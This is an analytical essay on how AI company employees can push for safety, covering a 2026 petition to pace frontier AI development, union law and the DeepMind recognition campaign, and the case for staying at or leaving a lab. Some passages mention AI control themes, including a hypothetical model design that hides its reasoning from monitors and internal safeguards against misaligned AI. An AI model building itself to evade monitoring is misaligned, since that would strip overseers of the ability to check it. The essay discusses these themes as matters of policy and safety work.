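An endorsement can also help staff later. An engineer who argues for a slower schedule can point out that her employer has already accepted the principle publicly, which makes her harder to dismiss.

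### Making private worries visible

Several signatories thought the petition's main value was that colleagues would see it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, argued that coordination becomes possible once people in rival companies and countries see that the others also want to slow down.

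Suppose 60 of 100 engineers privately want a slower schedule, but each believes that only five colleagues agree. Those who would speak up only with 20 allies stay silent. If 30 of the 60 sign a public list, the silent engineers learn that they have enough support, although nobody's view of AI has changed. A survey could reveal the same number, but a list also shows who signed, so a worried employee knows whom to talk to.

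The events of September fit this account. Jacob Coxon had signed the petition six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, Julie Steele and Andreas Kirsch, three employees of different companies who spoke publicly about the danger in the week he left, had also signed it. The petition may have made it easier for them to speak, but people who were already outspoken were also the most likely to sign, so the overlap is only weak evidence of an effect.

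### Did it ask for too little?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought the statement was progress but still "softpedaling". thezvi reproduces his criticism. Soares objected to its opening claim that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed", when many experts think AI has a substantial chance of destroying civilisation. He argued that engineers who thought a bridge was that dangerous would close it rather than write about better commutes. He also thought "emerging risks" could mean anything from today's hacking incidents to human extinction. He would have preferred a call for the option to stop before automated research ran out of control.

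thezvi agreed that stronger wording would have been more accurate, but argued that the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. The comments on the list support him. David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that pacing could do more harm than good if governments designed it badly. A request to slow down immediately would probably have kept Clyde and lost the other two.

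A milder request lowers the threshold for signing, so it attracts more people but reveals less about what each of them believes. The 1,324 signatures show that many insiders want the option to slow down, but not how many would use it this year or accept a smaller bonus as a result.

The more serious weakness is that the signatories did not say what they would do if the government refused. One reader of thezvi's post thought open letters work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, and doubted that this one could change US policy. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because they give officials cover to act. That is a real kind of influence, but it depends on officials who already want to act.

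### Whether it served the companies

A request addressed to Washington required very little of the companies. They could appear responsible, carry on at full speed and blame the absence of government tools. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, made a similar charge in September, when Amodei and Altman called for slower development. He told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and suggested they were acting partly out of fear of lawsuits over cyberattacks, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* adds that he saw signs of regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals.

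Sacks was partly right that companies don't need permission to slow down. OpenAI paused much of its development for two weeks in August without a law or a treaty, and Anthropic later delayed a training run. A long slowdown is harder because of what Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that all of them slow down, but it gains by going faster whatever its rivals do. Agreements between competitors can also break antitrust law, so the companies may have needed the government's permission for a joint slowdown.

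The claim about regulatory capture is harder to assess. Sacks thought the rules would help the largest companies, but Trump undercut this by asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, which suggests that the rules would hurt the companies. The effect depends on the type of rule, since an expensive licence would favour rich companies, while a limit on the largest training runs would mainly restrict the companies whose staff signed.

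Company interests explain the endorsements better than the signatures. An employee with shares in Anthropic may gain from the company's reputation for caution, but she could lose much more if AI development slowed.

### What followed by December 2026

The clearest sign of the petition's influence is that other people repeated its wording. On 3 September five state legislators who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called for coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked the companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, with independent checks. This went further than the petition by asking the companies to act before the federal government did, which Schulman had hoped for in his comment. Nine days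 later Amodei used the phrase in the title of his essay on slowing down. The shared phrase is decent evidence that people had read the petition, but many of them were already worried about the break-in.

Federal leaders, by contrast, opposed new restrictions on AI. On 14 September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium because he feared losing to China, and wanted technology companies to lead on safety.

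The White House Accord of 29 September did not grant the petition's request either. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the signatory companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and that the text allows its measures to become law later. But the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

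Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*, a Greek report drawing on the Washington Post, says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing an industry body for safety standards before Amodei's essay. The Post thought such a body could be a first step towards an agreement to slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, so the idea did not depend on the petition. Amodei also asked Washington for a limited exemption from antitrust rules so that companies could cooperate. By early December, the talks had not led to a joint limit on training.

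On the influence test, the petition made a fairly clear request, but its signatories had almost no leverage over the people it addressed. They had more leverage over their employers and did not use it. One signatory, Nicholas Joseph, leads pretraining at Anthropic. If he and the pretraining engineers had refused to start the next training run until rivals accepted a common limit, Anthropic could not easily have replaced them. But they would also have risked letting a less careful company take the lead, which is the danger the petition asked the government to remove.

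## Unions and the legal right to organise over safety

Organised workers can make a dangerous workplace safer. The best evidence comes from American coal mines, where miners were protecting their own lives, but most of the people an AI system could harm don't work for its developer. American labour law protects employees who act together over their own working conditions, but does much less for those who act on behalf of the public. By early December 2026 no frontier AI company had recognised a union for its researchers, though staff at Google DeepMind in London were soon to vote on one.

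### What unions changed in coal mines

In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) compared American underground mines with and without unions from 1993 to 2010. Her main analysis covered 2,635 mines, 355 of which had a union at some point. She compared injuries per hour worked, allowing for each mine's size, location, productivity, mining method and record of past injuries and penalties.

| Outcome | Unionised mines compared with others |
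|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% fewer |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations | 24% fewer |
| All reported injuries | 15% more |
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as repetitive strain | 35% more |

The figure for deaths is imprecise, with a plausible range of 29% to 83%, because only 353 miners died in the whole period. The range for traumatic injuries is 14% to 32%.

Total reported injuries were higher at unionised mines, probably because their miners reported more of what happened, like the nurses with better managers in Amy Edmondson's hospital study. A mine can hardly hide a death or an amputation, but a sore back enters the records only if the miner reports it and the employer accepts that work caused it. Miners without a union may not report injuries for fear of reprisal, and some union members may exaggerate theirs.

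The comparison can't prove that unions caused the difference in deaths. Only 6% of the mines gained or lost a union in those years, and about half of these went through a major disruption at around the same time, so before-and-after comparisons are of little use. Morantz had no data on miners' ages or pay at each mine. The unionised share of active mines also fell from 18% to 9%, and those that remained may have been unusually well run. But most researchers think dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would make the comparison understate the benefit of unions. Other researchers can't easily check the result, because the Department of Energy does not let Morantz share its data on which mines had unions.

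Having a union was evidently not enough by itself to reduce injuries. Studies of the 1970s and 1980s found no benefit, and in Morantz's own data the reduction in traumatic injuries was small enough to be chance before 1999, but over 30% after that. She suggests the union, the United Mine Workers, had got better at using the regulator's procedures and had expanded its safety programmes. Its contract with the main employers' association allowed local committees to inspect a mine themselves, accompany government inspectors and, in extreme cases, shut down a dangerous section. The reduction was largest in big mines, perhaps because small ones struggled to keep a committee going.

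Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl studied such committees in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995), using a 1990 survey of British workplaces. Manufacturing plants where unions chose all the staff members of a joint safety committee had 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 employees than plants where management alone decided safety arrangements. The plants may also have differed in other ways. Morantz notes that most studies of unions and injuries, across many industries, found no significant safety benefit.

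### When the danger falls on outsiders

An AI company could copy the structure of a mine safety committee. Elected researchers could inspect test records, join outside evaluators' meetings with management and halt a training run while someone investigated a fault.

AI researchers have a weaker personal motive than miners to organise over safety. A miner who accepts weaker roof supports for higher pay may die when the roof falls, whereas an AI researcher who accepts a shorter testing period keeps her whole bonus and shares the danger with everyone else. The United Mine Workers acted very differently when the danger fell on outsiders. It opposed the Kyoto Protocol and the Obama administration's limits on carbon emissions from power stations because both threatened miners' jobs.

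A union of AI staff could oppose a slowdown for the same reason, particularly if its members owned shares. OpenAI's employees had a share sale pending when they helped remove three directors in 2023. Many researchers sincerely fear a catastrophe and would bring that fear into a union, but a recognised union represents everybody in its unit, including people who think the danger is imaginary and joined for better pay.

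### What American law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they belong to a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), a company had fired seven machinists for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop after its furnace broke down. The Supreme Court ruled that the law protected them, although they had no union and had made no formal demand before leaving. Two employees acting together are enough for the protection to apply, and a single employee can be protected if she speaks for others or is trying to get them to act.

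The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline, assign or direct others. In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974) the Court also excluded managers who help to make company policy. Junior researchers have no authority over staff or budgets, so the Act covers most of them. It may not cover a team leader whose departure would delay the next model, so legal protection is often weakest for the staff with the most leverage.

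A group's purpose also matters. In 2004 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, held that two nurses were not protected when they called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were acting for the residents and not over their own working conditions. They would have had a much better case if they had complained that the heat was making them ill. A researcher who warns that a model could harm the public is in much the same position as those nurses.

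Protection from dismissal doesn't give employees a right to make the company negotiate. An American company has to bargain only with a union that has majority support among the relevant staff, and only over pay, hours and other conditions of employment. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the cleaners who worked there. The Supreme Court held that the company had to bargain over the effects on the cleaners, but not over the decision itself. Management can generally decide what a business makes, and for whom, without bargaining.

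Applied to AI companies, these rules would probably treat five common demands as follows:

| Demand | Protection for employees who press for it together | Duty to bargain over it with a recognised union |
|---|---|---|
| Rules against punishing whistleblowers | Strong, because the rules concern discipline | Probably |
| More safety staff | Fairly strong if the complaint is about workload, weak if it is only about the public | Over workload, but probably not over the research budget |
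| Outside audits | Uncertain, but better if the auditors also hear staff complaints | Probably not |
| Refusal to build a model design | Weak | Probably not |
| An industry slowdown | Weak if the aim is public safety, better if it is to save researchers' jobs | Only over the effects on jobs |

These are predictions from cases in other industries. Refusing to work on a design is especially risky because the Board does not protect partial strikes, even when the dispute is about working conditions. If ten engineers declined to work on a model that hides its reasoning but carried on with their other tasks, the Board would call that a partial strike. They would have a better claim if they stopped work altogether, provided they could connect the design to their own jobs.

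Appeals to government can be protected too. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the law protected a union newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage, but said some causes would be too remote from employees' interests at work to qualify. A petition like "Pacing the Frontier" would therefore have a stronger claim to protection if it asked the government to keep researchers from losing their jobs to automation.

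### Scott Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued that AI staff worried about safety should borrow the tactics of the labour movement. His argument has five main premises:

1. Skilled AI researchers are so scarce that a company can't afford to lose a dozen at once.
2. An informal group is enough, without an official ballot.
3. Many safety demands are also demands about the workplace.
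4. Employee groups at rival companies can make deals that the companies can't.
5. Researchers may lose their leverage soon, because AI could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027.

Some researchers have bargaining power because they are hard to replace. Google gave way in 2018 partly because it needed nine particular engineers. But junior researchers are usually easier to replace, and a strike by the people who test models could even speed up a release. The engineers who keep training runs going would be the most effective strikers, so organisers would have to persuade them as well as the safety team.

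Alexander is right that an informal group gets legal protection. He suggests that two employees could stand behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union". The company couldn't lawfully dismiss them for belonging to the group or discussing their working conditions, but it could ignore them. He accepts this because he expects the scarcity of researchers to make managers negotiate. He also thinks employees can strike over purely public issues, since a company would hesitate to dismiss dozens of researchers whether or not the law allowed it. That may be true of dozens, but two employees would have little protection beyond the law.

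The law is also slow. The machinists at Washington Aluminum walked out in January 1959 and won their case in May 1962. Alexander counts delay as an advantage for groups with borderline-legal tactics, because powerful AI may arrive before the courts rule. The same delay would hurt a researcher whose company had fired her illegally. A company can also legally hire permanent replacements during a strike over pay or conditions. Alexander describes this as a way to fire the strikers afterwards, but they keep a right to return when suitable jobs open up.

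Alexander proposes starting with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. This would threaten researchers' jobs, so the issue might attract colleagues who don't fear catastrophe. He concedes that a more obvious argument, that human extinction would worsen working conditions, would probably fail in law because extinction would harm everybody equally. The job argument is legally stronger, but a company could settle the dispute without slowing the automation of research, by promising researchers five years' pay if AI replaces them. That would satisfy members who had joined to protect their income.

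The claim about deals across companies depends heavily on who makes the deal. Alexander imagines OpenAI's managers ordering a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. OpenAI's staff group would ask its counterpart at Anthropic to promise to strike if Anthropic built it. Each company could then hold back without fear of the other, though he admits that Meta or DeepSeek could still go ahead.

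American antitrust law treats workers more leniently than companies. Under *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), a union is largely exempt while it pursues its own interests and does not combine with non-labour groups. But in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a union loses its exemption if it agrees with one set of employers to impose terms on their competitors. The two staff groups would therefore be safest legally if they acted independently and over their own working conditions. The risk would be greatest if executives had quietly encouraged the arrangement, yet one of Alexander's arguments for it is that staff could act when executives' "hands are tied". He acknowledges that his example may be on the border of legality but expects any penalty to be weak, which is optimistic because antitrust law allows triple damages.

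If researchers' leverage is about to fall, they have good reason to act quickly and to seek commitments that will outlast it. An informal promise made under threat of a strike in 2027 would be worth little in 2029 if AI could do the strikers' jobs by then. American courts can enforce a written contract between a company and a union, so formal bargaining is more valuable than Alexander allows.

His proposal is also useful to staff who trust their employer. Companies find it hard to make believable promises because nobody inside can hold them to their word. A staff group that would publicly object to a broken promise could make those promises more believable. For example, Anthropic's engineers, unlike outsiders, could see whether the company had delayed its training run in November 2026.

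### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff and the Alphabet Workers Union

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is close to the informal model. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Irish Times reported that the coalition wants stronger safeguards and aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin asked people staying in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage. Alexander says the coalition already supports interested employees. It has published no membership figures, no company has recognised it, and no policy change can yet be traced to it.

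The Alphabet Workers Union is older and broader. It began in January 2021 with a little over 200 members at Google and its parent company, and had about 1,400 a few years later, less than 1% of the workforce. It admits both employees and contractors, and campaigns on pay, job security and the ethics of Google's products. Google does not recognise it as a bargaining agent for its engineers. In 2023 a team of YouTube Music contractors in Texas voted 41 to 0 to join. The vote gave them a legal claim, but Google could do without their labour. It refused to bargain, arguing that another firm employed them, and the team lost its jobs in February 2024 when the contract with that firm ended.

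Union membership is low across the industry. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, cites official figures showing that 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with about 10% of workers elsewhere. High pay and share options probably explain much of the difference.

### The campaign at Google DeepMind

The campaign in London has got further than either. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition jointly with another union, Unite. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that other staff had no vote, so the 98% measures support only among people who had already joined the union. The unions have not published their membership numbers at DeepMind. They wanted Google to end military use of its AI by the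 United States and Israel, restore the weapons pledge it dropped in 2025 and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds.

Google refused voluntary recognition on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains that if such talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognise them.

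A change in British law that April made this route easier. According to Paris Smith's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a union can now apply if 10% of the relevant staff are members, and it wins if a simple majority of those voting support it. At DeepMind, where the vote would cover about 1,200 people, the union would need about 120 members to apply. If 600 people voted, 301 votes would be enough to win, whereas the old rules also required the support of 40% of the whole group, or 480 people. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that the vote had not yet taken place and that organisers hoped for a turnout above half.

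Winning recognition would not give the unions a say over military contracts or model releases. They applied to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and business strategy falls outside that scope, according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. DeepMind's managers say the same in reply to the demand for a right to refuse projects, and they are probably right if the committee orders recognition. But an employer can voluntarily agree to bargain over more, including the "allocation of work or duties", as Lewis Silkin's *Trade Union Recognition* (2026) notes, and that could include a right to refuse projects. British agreements of this kind are rarely enforceable in court, however, so if Google broke one, the union's last resort would be a strike.

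Recognised British unions can also appoint safety representatives with a legal right to inspect the workplace. This right resembles the power of the miners' committees, but the law covers hazards at work, such as bad wiring, and gives the representatives no authority over harm a model might cause to people outside the company.

The most concrete change so far came through publicity. DeepMind's contracts barred staff from criticising the company for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher, formally objected in September without success. On 21 October, after resigning, he published the clause, and Sofia Liguori, who had also resigned, criticised it on the BBC. Dozens of staff then joined an internal discussion of it. Nine days later an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the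 clause against people who left, and by 3 November the company had dropped the lifelong restriction for new recruits. It did not change existing contracts, though Steinhorn reports that Google is considering amending them. The union did not negotiate the change, though Liguori had helped to organise it and the approaching vote may have made managers more cautious.

Another British union, Prospect, reached an agreement with Google in November that lets it meet staff in the company's offices. The agreement covers about 7,000 people but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, and Google said it signed to comply with the new employment law. Prospect can use the meetings to recruit, but the agreement gives it no right to bargain.

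DeepMind's organisers have also discussed "research strikes", in which staff would stop work on products such as Gemini. British unions can strike without recognition if they hold a proper ballot, but the dispute must be mainly about matters such as working conditions or the allocation of work. A strike for the right to refuse a project might qualify, but one to make Google cancel a military contract would be much more open to challenge. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* reports that Liguori now thinks the staff should have gone on strike in 2026 anyway, because petitions had not been enough.

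## The argument over staying or leaving

People can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about whether to help build it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about the danger, but stayed. Both knew the usual argument for staying, which is that if one company stops alone, a less worried rival takes the lead. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon no longer thought that argument was a good enough reason to work there, while Hubinger still did.

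The case for staying is strongest at companies with few careful staff, while people who will say publicly why they left have the strongest case for leaving. Much of the remaining disagreement is about quantities that nobody has measured.

### The case for staying

The case rests on four premises:

1. Whoever replaces a worried employee will probably care less about safety.
2. Insiders can influence what the company does.
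3. Insiders can warn the world about dangers that outsiders can't see.
4. Careful staff will matter most in a crisis, so they should be there when it comes.

People who make the replacement argument can take the danger seriously. One reader of *Do you work at an AI lab?*, a blunt call to resign, put the chance that AI will kill everyone above 50% and still advised staff to stay. The reader expected a replacement to be almost as good at making AI more capable and to care far less about the risk. This assumes that equally skilled engineers are easier to find than equally careful ones. That can be true at some companies, but at Anthropic, where many staff are worried, the next recruit may be just as careful. A reply to Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues instead that an organisation's beliefs follow those of its members, so each worried person shifts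 them a little. That is plausible, though newcomers usually adopt a workplace's norms more than they change them.

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) of the nonprofit Redwood Research imagined a company in a great hurry that pays only lip service to the risk of misaligned AI but employs ten people who take it seriously. They have perhaps 3% of its computing power and can adopt only measures that take few resources and make nobody else's work harder. Shlegeris thought they could still reduce the risk substantially. A commenter with experience at Google replied that almost no useful measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected, and that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little. But the commenter thought that even 0.3% of the computing power would allow some useful work, and that the ten could probably review the company's own use of its models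 after the fact. Two OpenAI employees also asked for monitoring before the Hugging Face break-in, but executives turned them down, so even a feasible measure can still need the support of someone powerful.

A junior researcher who hopes to raise the alarm may never see the danger, because a company worried about leaks can confine its most sensitive work to a small trusted group. She also probably gets only one chance to blow the whistle, so she may keep waiting for clearer evidence until it is too late. Hubinger is a good counterexample, since he said publicly, while still employed at Anthropic, that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence, and he could say it again. But he is senior, and his company tolerates such remarks. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers a few weeks later, and whatever its reasons, juniors there are unlikely to have felt freer to speak.

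The reader who advised staff to stay wanted them there so that many of them could one day press their bosses to pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* gives another reason to stay. If a pause would anger many employees, some might secretly continue the work or take their skills to a rival, so managers have a strong incentive never to pause. A company whose staff want a pause can pause more easily.

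People who stay at a company to act in a crisis can wait indefinitely for one. Being present isn't enough either. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back the chief executive. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* also warns staff at frontier companies that their influence "may disappear soon". Defenders of staying can answer that this is a reason to use influence early. They can add that staying preserves the option to resign next year, whereas people who leave can rarely return, but this argument works only if the person who stays really would resign then.

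### The case for leaving

Critics of the companies also rely on four premises:

1. An employee's work speeds up a dangerous project.
2. Her presence makes the company look more responsible than it is.
3. Pay and colleagues gradually change her judgement.
4. Her departure tells the public something.

Remmelt Ellen argues that the point about speed applies even to safety researchers, because methods for inspecting and correcting models also help engineers turn them into products, and a manager can order a researcher to do work she never signed up for. The fullest reply comes from Joe Carlsmith, who spent almost seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying AI risk, and joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he accepts that a new employee will by default strengthen whatever the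 organisation is already doing. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He also argues that a particular person's work can be worthwhile even if the company's overall effect is bad.

Almost any employee could believe that she is such an exception. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* therefore assesses each role separately, and concludes that "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks these jobs are the best option for some of its readers, but that some roles might be extremely harmful. This is probably right. An engineer who makes training 5% faster has a much weaker claim to be an exception than a colleague who tests models for dangerous behaviour.

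Staff may also unintentionally lend a company credibility. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) suggests that the public may think the danger is small because the people who know the technology best keep working on it. Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" join the companies. When Carlsmith announced his move, the activist Holly Elmore commented only "Sellout", according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*.

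An employee can reduce this problem by saying what she thinks. Carlsmith wrote that the technology had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He also listed parts of Anthropic's record that he disliked, such as its old secret non-disparagement agreements. Under the terms he negotiated, he needs approval only to write about his own work there. But far more people will learn where he works than will read his long post, and one reader thought the post fully justified not taking the job. The objection is stronger against employees who share his fears and say nothing.

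Carlsmith largely concedes that a company can change its employees' judgement. He writes that people absorb the views of those around them, and that owning shares in a company makes it harder to push for anything that would cost it money. He had published his main views before joining, planned to keep talking to people who disagree, and meant to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave. But he would not rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views, because they might be right. That is a fair objection to treating every change of mind as corruption. If an employee wrote down what she believed before joining, and why, it would help her check whether new evidence explains a later change. Many junior researchers join before they have worked out their views, so they have no earlier position to compare with.

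Resignations vary widely in how much public attention they attract. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares three posts that said similar things. Coxon's passed 100 million views within days, while Jan Leike's in May 2024 drew 6.1 million and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 drew about one million in two days. Leike was much more senior than Coxon, so rank doesn't explain the difference. Lichtenberg thinks timing does, because by September most Americans had turned against new data centres and were ready to hear criticism of AI companies. Lichtenberg also points out that a claim can spread because it is already spreading, so a large audience is no evidence that it is true.

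Most people who leave don't try to reach the public. Shlegeris had talked to many who left leading companies because they found them insufficiently cautious, and most had not directly criticised their employer afterwards. They had mainly found the work unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Even Coxon's resignation carried more weight because colleagues who stayed backed him up.

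### A simple model

A toy calculation helps to show where the two sides disagree. Let the net benefit to the world of one person's leaving be

$$S + (1 - r)W - pV$$

$S$ is the value of the public signal. $W$ is the harm avoided if the person's work went undone, and $r$ is the share of that work a replacement would supply. $p$ is the chance that staying would later prove decisive, and $V$ is the good it would do in that case. The units are arbitrary and all the numbers here are invented.

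Suppose $r$ is 0.9, $W$ is 10, $p$ is 0.05 and $V$ is 100. Leaving avoids only 1 unit of harm, because a replacement does nine-tenths of the work, and gives up 5 units of expected future influence. A silent resignation ($S = 0$) therefore scores −4, while one with a public value of 10 scores +6. With these numbers, the person should leave only if $S$ is greater than 4.

Nobody knows any of these inputs well. A company could estimate part of $r$ by checking how long vacancies last and whether projects slip, but this would miss any work that rivals may do instead. The value of $r$ also falls when many people leave together, since ten engineers are harder to replace than one. The value of $S$ becomes clear only afterwards. The most troublesome term is $pV$, because it multiplies a small probability by a large benefit. No employee could tell whether $p$ is 1% or 5%, but the silent resignation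 scores 0 at 1% and −4 at 5%.

The answer also depends on the job:

| Person | S | r | W | p | V | Score for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | 0.5 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 | 0 |
| Safety researcher whose work reduces the danger | 2 | 0.5 | −10 | 0.05 | 100 | −8 |
| Safety researcher whose work mainly improves the product | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | 100 | +2 |
| Famous scientist | 20 | 0.7 | 20 | 0.2 | 100 | +6 |

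The junior engineer's score is close to zero because she is easy to replace, has little influence and will probably attract little attention. Her $S$ of 0.5 could be an average over a hundred such resignations, of which one spreads as Coxon's did and is worth 50 and the rest are worth nothing.

Whether the safety researcher should stay or leave depends on whether $W$ is positive or negative. It is negative if her work prevents harm, as Carlsmith believes some people's work at Anthropic does, and positive if Ellen is right that such work mostly helps the company sell more capable models. Carlsmith and Ellen could therefore give her opposite advice even if they agreed on every other number.

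A famous scientist has a larger audience but also more to lose by leaving, because managers listen to her, so fame alone doesn't settle whether she should go. If her chance of being decisive were 30% instead of 20%, her score would drop from +6 to −4.

The model leaves out what the person would do after leaving, which may matter more than any factor it includes. Carlsmith expects that if he leaves Anthropic, it will most likely be because he could do better work elsewhere. For the junior engineer, the model's terms cancel out, so a useful job at an outside evaluator would be enough reason to leave, and the lack of one might be enough reason to stay.

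### Who can afford to leave, and who remains

The model also leaves out the cost to the person who resigns, which can be especially high for juniors. An engineer whose shares vest evenly over four years gives up three-quarters of them if she resigns after one, whereas a colleague who joined four years ago keeps all of her first grant. Coxon's OpenAI shares gave him a financial cushion that someone in her first job doesn't have.

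Visas can be a bigger obstacle than money. Workers in the United States on an H-1B visa, which ties them to a sponsoring employer, generally have 60 days to find another sponsor after losing their job. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the country's top AI researchers were educated abroad, though many of them will have become citizens or permanent residents. *What if AI safety employees unionised* (2026) suggests that nonprofits could sponsor people who resign over safety. It treats all nonprofits as exempt from the annual cap on these visas, but only some are. The sponsors would have to offer real jobs, possibly to dozens of people at once. Without such help, public resignations will come disproportionately from people with savings and secure residence, and the silence of the others will be weak evidence of what they think.

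Departures also change the company. If mainly the worried leave, the remaining staff will be less cautious on average, and managers will find it harder to carry out a future pause. The size of this effect depends on how many careful people the company had. Losing one of ten removes a tenth of the internal pressure for safety, while losing one of 300 makes little difference. Shlegeris therefore tends to advise people against leaving companies with very few safety staff, depending on their skills, but does not apply this to Anthropic because it has many. However, companies with few safety staff are often the least inclined to listen to them.

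Someone who leaves can still help those who stay. Shlegeris wants outside researchers to develop safety methods that a handful of insiders could put into practice with few resources. A departing researcher who knows how the company works would be well suited to this work, if confidentiality rules allowed it.

### Deciding in advance

An employee can try to combine the advantages of staying and leaving by deciding beforehand what would make her resign. She keeps her influence for now and has some protection against getting used to things she would once have refused. The best time to write down such conditions is before joining, when she has no shares to lose and no colleagues to disappoint. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he said that if he couldn't write publicly as he wished, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also thought that Anthropic might one day need to drop out of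 the race, but did not specify what should make it do so.

*What if AI safety employees unionised* describes how a private commitment can fail. A researcher writes that she will quit if her company starts racing to build AGI, and tells her boss, who nods seriously. Months later the company abandons its safety promises. Her threat is too small to change the decision, and if she stays, her next threat will be less convincing. Quitting would also end her bargaining power, so the threat is useful mainly before she carries it out.

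The wording of the condition matters a great deal. "Starts racing" is so vague that she could always decide it hadn't happened yet. "Releases a model that the testing team has not approved" is much easier to check, but it wouldn't be met if the company rushed the tests and pressured the team into approving the model. A better condition would also set a minimum testing time and name someone outside the company to judge whether the condition had been met. Even that condition could turn out to be wrong, because she may learn that the tests were unnecessary. As a compromise, she could promise that if the condition is met, she will either resign or explain in writing to a few trusted outsiders why she hasn't.

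A shared commitment to resign would put more pressure on an employer than an individual one. *What if AI safety employees unionised* proposes that many employees sign the same conditions for resigning, with a third party keeping their names secret and telling the employer only how many have signed. The conditions would have to be serious enough for people to give up millions of dollars over them, but not so extreme that resigning would come too late to help.

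*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a temporary stoppage instead. Each signatory would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough people at every leading company promised the same. They could take leave or work only on safety. Nobody would have to go first or hand the lead to a rival, which answers the main reason people give for staying. By its own account, the proposal has no safe way yet to verify where signatories work without alerting their employers.

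The requirement that every company take part is also the proposal's greatest weakness. The proposal initially lists seven companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If the threshold were 50 people at each, and six companies had 200 signatories while the seventh had 40, 1,240 people would have promised to stop and none of them would have to. Whether the pledge took effect would therefore depend on the company with the least worried staff. Dropping that company would make the pledge easier to trigger, but the signatories would then stop while a less cautious rival carried on.
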